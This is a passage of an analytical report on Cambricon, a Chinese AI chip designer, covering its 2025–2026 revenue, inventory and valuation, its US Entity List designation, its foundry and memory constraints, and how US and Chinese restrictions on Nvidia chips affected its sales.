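|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 2025 | 1.11 | | 0.36 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.77 | | 0.68 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.73 | | 0.57 |
| Q4 2025 | 1.89 | | 0.45 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.89 | 160% | 1.01 |
| Q2 2026 | 3.11 | 76% | 1.30 |
| Q3 2026 | 3.53 | 104% | 1.40 |

Li (2026) concluded in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* that the company had "largely settled" whether it could make money. The evidence supports this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 55% both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026, so its growth did not come from price cuts. It also increased research spending by 45% in the first nine months of 2026, to 1.23 billion yuan, as Peddie reports.

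Cambricon's 2025 profit was almost the same before and after tax, presumably because it could use earlier losses to reduce its tax bill. This temporary benefit made the result look somewhat better.

Growth slowed sharply in the second quarter of 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026), citing Caixin, points to supply constraints and more competition at home. The slowdown was partly due to comparison with a strong quarter a year earlier. But revenue also rose only 8% from the first quarter to the second, and 14% from the second to the third, so the very fast growth of early 2025 had ended.

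Inventory is harder to interpret. It rose from 4.94 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 11.67 billion at the end of September 2026. At a gross margin of 55%, the goods Cambricon sold in the third quarter cost it about 1.6 billion yuan. At that pace, the inventory would last almost two years.

A company preparing to double or triple its sales would want such a stockpile, particularly when chips and memory are scarce. Inventory at Hygon, another Chinese chip designer, also rose, by 39% to 8.9 billion yuan, according to Ge (2026) in *Chart of the Day*. Cambricon's more than doubled over the same nine months. If Cambricon's customers switch to other chips, it could be left with more ageing parts like those it has already written down. The purchases also use up cash. Operating cash flow was negative 84 million yuan in the third quarter, despite the record profit.

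### The share price

On 30 June 2026 Cambricon became the first STAR Market company to reach a market value of 1 trillion yuan, as Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit...* reported. That was about 485 times its 2025 profit. Even if Cambricon kept earning at the rate of its first nine months for the rest of 2026, the ratio would be about 200.

The shares then fell 43%, from 1,595.55 yuan to 913 yuan on 27 October, when the company was worth 574.1 billion yuan. Ge links the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, as investors doubted the returns on AI spending. Zheng (2026) reports in *Cambricon's Share Price Back Above 1,000 Yuan* that the price had partly recovered by 27 November, to 1,093.91 yuan during trading. The company's market value of 687.3 billion yuan was still about 165 times its profit over the previous four reported quarters.

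Cambricon itself had already warned investors in August 2025 that its share price had risen far more than its peers' and might no longer reflect the company's fundamentals, as Smith reports. Its market value briefly reached 580 billion yuan around that time, according to TrendForce. Fourteen months later the company was worth slightly less, although its profits had grown several times over, because investors had already priced in that growth in 2025.

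Investors who buy at the November 2026 price need Cambricon to grow much more. The company would have to earn about 23 billion yuan a year for that price to equal 30 times earnings. At its current net margin of 39%, that would require almost 59 billion yuan in annual revenue. Cambricon's goal is at least 100 billion yuan of revenue in total from 2026 to 2028. If it only just meets its 2026 target, it will need to average 43 billion yuan a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach that goal.

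Morningstar's *Cambricon Technologies Corp Ltd Class A Analysis*, published on 3 December 2026, calls the shares of Chinese AI chip designers "grossly overvalued" and says the companies have no lasting protection against competitors. It still expects Cambricon's revenue to grow by an average of 89% a year to 2028. At a steady 89%, revenue over the three years would come to about 79 billion yuan, a fifth less than Cambricon's goal. Morningstar expects Cambricon's share of domestic chips to rise from 7% in 2025 to a peak of 17% by 2027, before Huawei and the internet companies' own chips gain ground.

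## Did US export controls hold Cambricon back or create its market

US export controls cut Cambricon off from its main foundry. They also limited what Nvidia could sell in China, which left Chinese companies short of its chips and looking for substitutes. These effects came from separate rules, and Washington could have adopted either without the other. Beijing has also restricted Nvidia chips. In November 2026, about 600,000 that Washington had allowed China to buy were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in.

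### The December 2022 listing

The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who sends them goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations needs a licence. The list does not stop investors from buying a company's shares, and UBS bought shares in Cambricon in 2025. The regulations also generally exclude published open-source software such as PyTorch.

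The Commerce Department announced on 15 December 2022 that it was adding Cambricon to the Entity List. The rule took effect on the 16th, with an exception for goods already in transit, and was published in the Federal Register on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) lists ten companies with Cambricon in their names, including the parent company and the car-chip unit, Xingge. ICT, Cambricon's second-largest shareholder, is in the same group of 21 organisations.

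The stated reason was that all 21 had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". Officials described the 21 as major developers, makers and sellers of AI chips, and said they "are, or have close ties to," government organisations that support the military and the defence industry.

That wording covers very different organisations. One of the 21 is a laboratory whose address is at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Several others belong to China Electronics Technology Group, a state defence-electronics company. Officials did not specify which of the 21 support the military and which have ties to organisations that do. They also cited no contract, shipment or military customer of Cambricon's. ICT's stake is evidence of a tie to a government body, but the published text does not document what ICT did for the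 military.

Officials may well have had more evidence than they published. The law requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing but does not require the government to disclose them, and the rule that listed Cambricon was exempt from public comment. In its annual reports, Cambricon has treated the listing mainly as a business problem, warning investors that it threatens the stability of the company's supply chain.

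Cambricon appears to still be on the list in December 2026, as there is no public sign of its removal. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The listing came with two severe conditions. One was a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse licences by default. The other was a footnote 4 designation, which brings in the foreign direct product rule. Of the 36 organisations the Commerce Department added that day, only these 21 received the designation. The memory maker Yangtze Memory, for example, did not.

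Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave the United States, so they would not cover a wafer that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to China. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to such goods if they meet two tests:

1. The maker used certain American software or technology, or made the goods in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology.
2. A footnote 4 company is the buyer, recipient or user, or the goods will go into something that it makes, buys or orders.

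Advanced foundries everywhere use American machines and design software, so TSMC's chips for Cambricon meet both tests. *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) predicted that the rule would "severely restrict" the companies' access to such foreign-made goods.

### From design software to memory

Cambricon had bought its chip design software mainly from Cadence and Synopsys, two American companies that now need licences to supply it with new versions or technical support. The damage to its design work is hard to see from outside, since Cambricon has continued to design chips.

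Losing TSMC was more serious. Cambricon turned to the 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading foundry. TSMC also runs 5-, 3- and 2-nanometre processes, which fit more circuits into the same area and use less energy for the same work. Cambricon's designers must therefore compete with Nvidia using older manufacturing technology.

As written, the foreign direct product rule also covers chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon with American machines. But SMIC has itself been on the Entity List since December 2020, and US officials have much less power over a Chinese foundry with mostly Chinese customers than over TSMC.

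SMIC does not have enough capacity to meet demand. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes this shortage as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than any limits on Chinese companies' ability to design chips.

A low yield, meaning that few of the chips in a production run work, makes the shortage worse. Bloomberg reported in December 2025, along with the 500,000-accelerator plan, that only about 20% of the dies for the Siyuan 590 and 690 worked. Cambricon responded that media reports about its products, customers, supply and capacity were false and misleading, but it didn't give a yield figure of its own.

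If the 20% figure is right, it reduces Cambricon's output more than its profit. A standard wafer has room for about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a foundry can print. Of those, 13 work at a 20% yield and 39 at a 60% yield. Making 300,000 accelerators with one such die each would take about 23,000 wafers at the lower yield and 7,700 at the higher. Even if a wafer cost 100,000 yuan, a working die at the lower yield would cost about 7,700 yuan, a seventh of Cambricon's average selling price in 2025. A poor yield is therefore compatible with the company's healthy profit margin, but it uses up wafers that Cambricon cannot easily replace.

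The accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Cambricon's listing restricted its purchases from them in 2022, and in December 2024 Washington extended controls on this memory to all of China. No Chinese company was yet producing it in volume in November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own high-bandwidth memory but did not name the source.

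Memory costs have already pushed up chip prices. Cambricon raised the indicated price of the 690 by 20% to 30% within two months, according to Reuters sources cited in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT card by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan. Export controls are only part of the reason, because AI companies elsewhere are competing for the same memory.

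Cambricon appears to have fallen well short of the reported production plan in 2026. At the 2025 average price, its revenue for the first nine months equals sales of about 173,000 chips, while three quarters of the planned 500,000 would be 375,000. If its chips were more expensive on average than in 2025, it sold even fewer. This is consistent with Caixin's point about supply constraints, and Li also treats supply capacity as the key to further growth.

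Cambricon could be short of chips despite its large inventory, because the total includes materials and unfinished goods. It could have plenty of processors but too little memory to complete them. Cambricon also holds part of the stock because its supply is insecure, and it has already had to write down stockpiled materials that grew old.

Cambricon might eventually have lost access to TSMC even without the listing. In November 2024 US officials ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers generally, Reuters reported. The listing may therefore have ended Cambricon's access about two years early. It may also have forced the company to learn to work with SMIC before some of its Chinese rivals had to, though there is no direct evidence that this gave it an advantage.

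### How Nvidia's chips became scarce

The US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence in October 2022, two months before it listed Cambricon. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, but the government restricted several of those a year later. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

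By then Beijing was itself discouraging purchases of foreign AI chips. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told leading technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's China-only cards, the Financial Times reported. In November, according to Reuters, Beijing barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. President Trump then agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

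Few of those chips arrived. Li described deliveries as negligible in July 2026 (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). James reported that the first deliveries came in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Washington was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

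Beijing's policy favours companies like Cambricon most in inference. Chinese officials told technology companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese processors for running finished models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes this account to The Information. The story also revealed the stockpile of 600,000 Nvidia chips, about five times as many chips as Cambricon sold in 2025.

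As of December 2026, Chinese companies can buy very few Nvidia AI chips legally:

- **Blackwell data-centre chips:** US rules bar their export to China. Sellers were offering servers containing them on the unofficial market for more than 20 million yuan each.
- **H200:** Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip to China and has no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).
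- **RTX Pro 5500:** Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore* calls this graphics card the most powerful Nvidia product that Chinese companies can legally obtain. Nvidia can supply only a small part of what they want.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, with a total list price of over US$35 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill 5% to 10% of the orders. A later report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, put the share at 1% of US$70 billion, or about 60,000 cards at the list price.

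Chinese companies also cannot easily avoid the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. On 15 November 2026 Washington issued a rule on remote access through data centres in other countries. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### Cambricon's sales beside the measures

The table sets the main measures beside Cambricon's revenue, in billions of yuan.

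| Period | Measures | Revenue |
|---|---|---:|
| 2022 | US restricts Nvidia's best chips (October) and lists Cambricon (December) | 0.73 |
| 2023 | US restricts weaker Nvidia chips (October) | 0.71 |
| 2024 | US stops TSMC's advanced AI chips for China (November) and restricts memory (December) | 1.17 |
| Q1 2025 | Nvidia can still sell the H20 | 1.11 |
| Q2 2025 | US halts H20 sales (April) | 1.77 |
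| Q3 2025 | US allows the H20 again (July); Beijing discourages purchases | 1.73 |
| Q4 2025 | Beijing bars foreign chips from state-funded data centres (November); US agrees to H200 sales (December) | 1.89 |
| Q1 2026 | US begins case-by-case H200 licensing (January) | 2.89 |
| Q2 2026 | Reuters reports ten approved H200 buyers (May) | 3.11 |
| Q3 2026 | Beijing limits H200 purchases; first deliveries (August) | 3.53 |

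The controls did not immediately create a market for Cambricon. Its revenue fell slightly in 2023, the first full year after the US restricted Nvidia's sales to China and added Cambricon to the Entity List. Revenue had already jumped by early 2025, while Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China, so the halt to H20 sales that April cannot explain the start of the boom.

Other changes came at about the same time. Cambricon had reportedly just begun volume production of the 590. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that increased interest in running AI, and Chinese internet companies were spending more on computing. Even the rise after the H20 halt may partly reflect orders from months earlier, because chips take months to make.

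The 2026 figures point more towards Beijing's influence. Cambricon's revenue roughly doubled from a year earlier while Washington was easing its rules on the H200, but Chinese officials kept most of those chips out. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) likewise attributed Nvidia's retreat to both geopolitics and China's drive for self-reliance.

What buyers choose is better evidence than the dates. By the end of October 2026, an eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per card, including the rest of the server, or roughly three times the price of Huawei's 950DT card. Many Chinese companies clearly still want Nvidia's chips, particularly for training, so scarcity must account for some of Cambricon's sales. But demand exceeds supply by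 so much that each additional Nvidia chip sold would not necessarily mean one fewer sale for Cambricon.

### Whether the controls worked

Alan Estevez, then the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said in 2022 that the controls aimed to restrict China's use of AI and advanced computing for "military modernization and human rights abuses". US officials did not set out to make Cambricon unprofitable. They defended the 2026 remote-access rule in similar terms to Estevez's, as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

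The controls should be judged by how much computing power China has compared with what it would otherwise have bought, so Cambricon's profits do not show that they failed. The unfilled orders and high unofficial prices suggest that China has much less. Cambricon and Huawei together shipped fewer than a million accelerators in 2025, and Cambricon's place on the US Entity List probably helped to keep its share small.

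Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, was more concerned about who would supply China in the long run. He argued that Chinese developers who could not get American chips would build their software around Chinese chips and, by buying them, finance Nvidia's future competitors. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His opponents in Washington wanted to deprive Chinese AI developers of computing power and preserve the American lead.

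Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but Cambricon fits the process he described. Its sales now pay for a growing research budget, and its engineers have adapted leading Chinese models to its chips, which will remain useful even if Nvidia returns.

His remedy is less convincing, because Nvidia did not regain the market after Washington allowed it to sell the H200. Beijing could still refuse the imports, and it reserved much of the inference work for Chinese chips. If Beijing released the stockpile held in Hong Kong, Cambricon would probably face the most competition in training, where the H200 is strongest and Cambricon's record is weakest.
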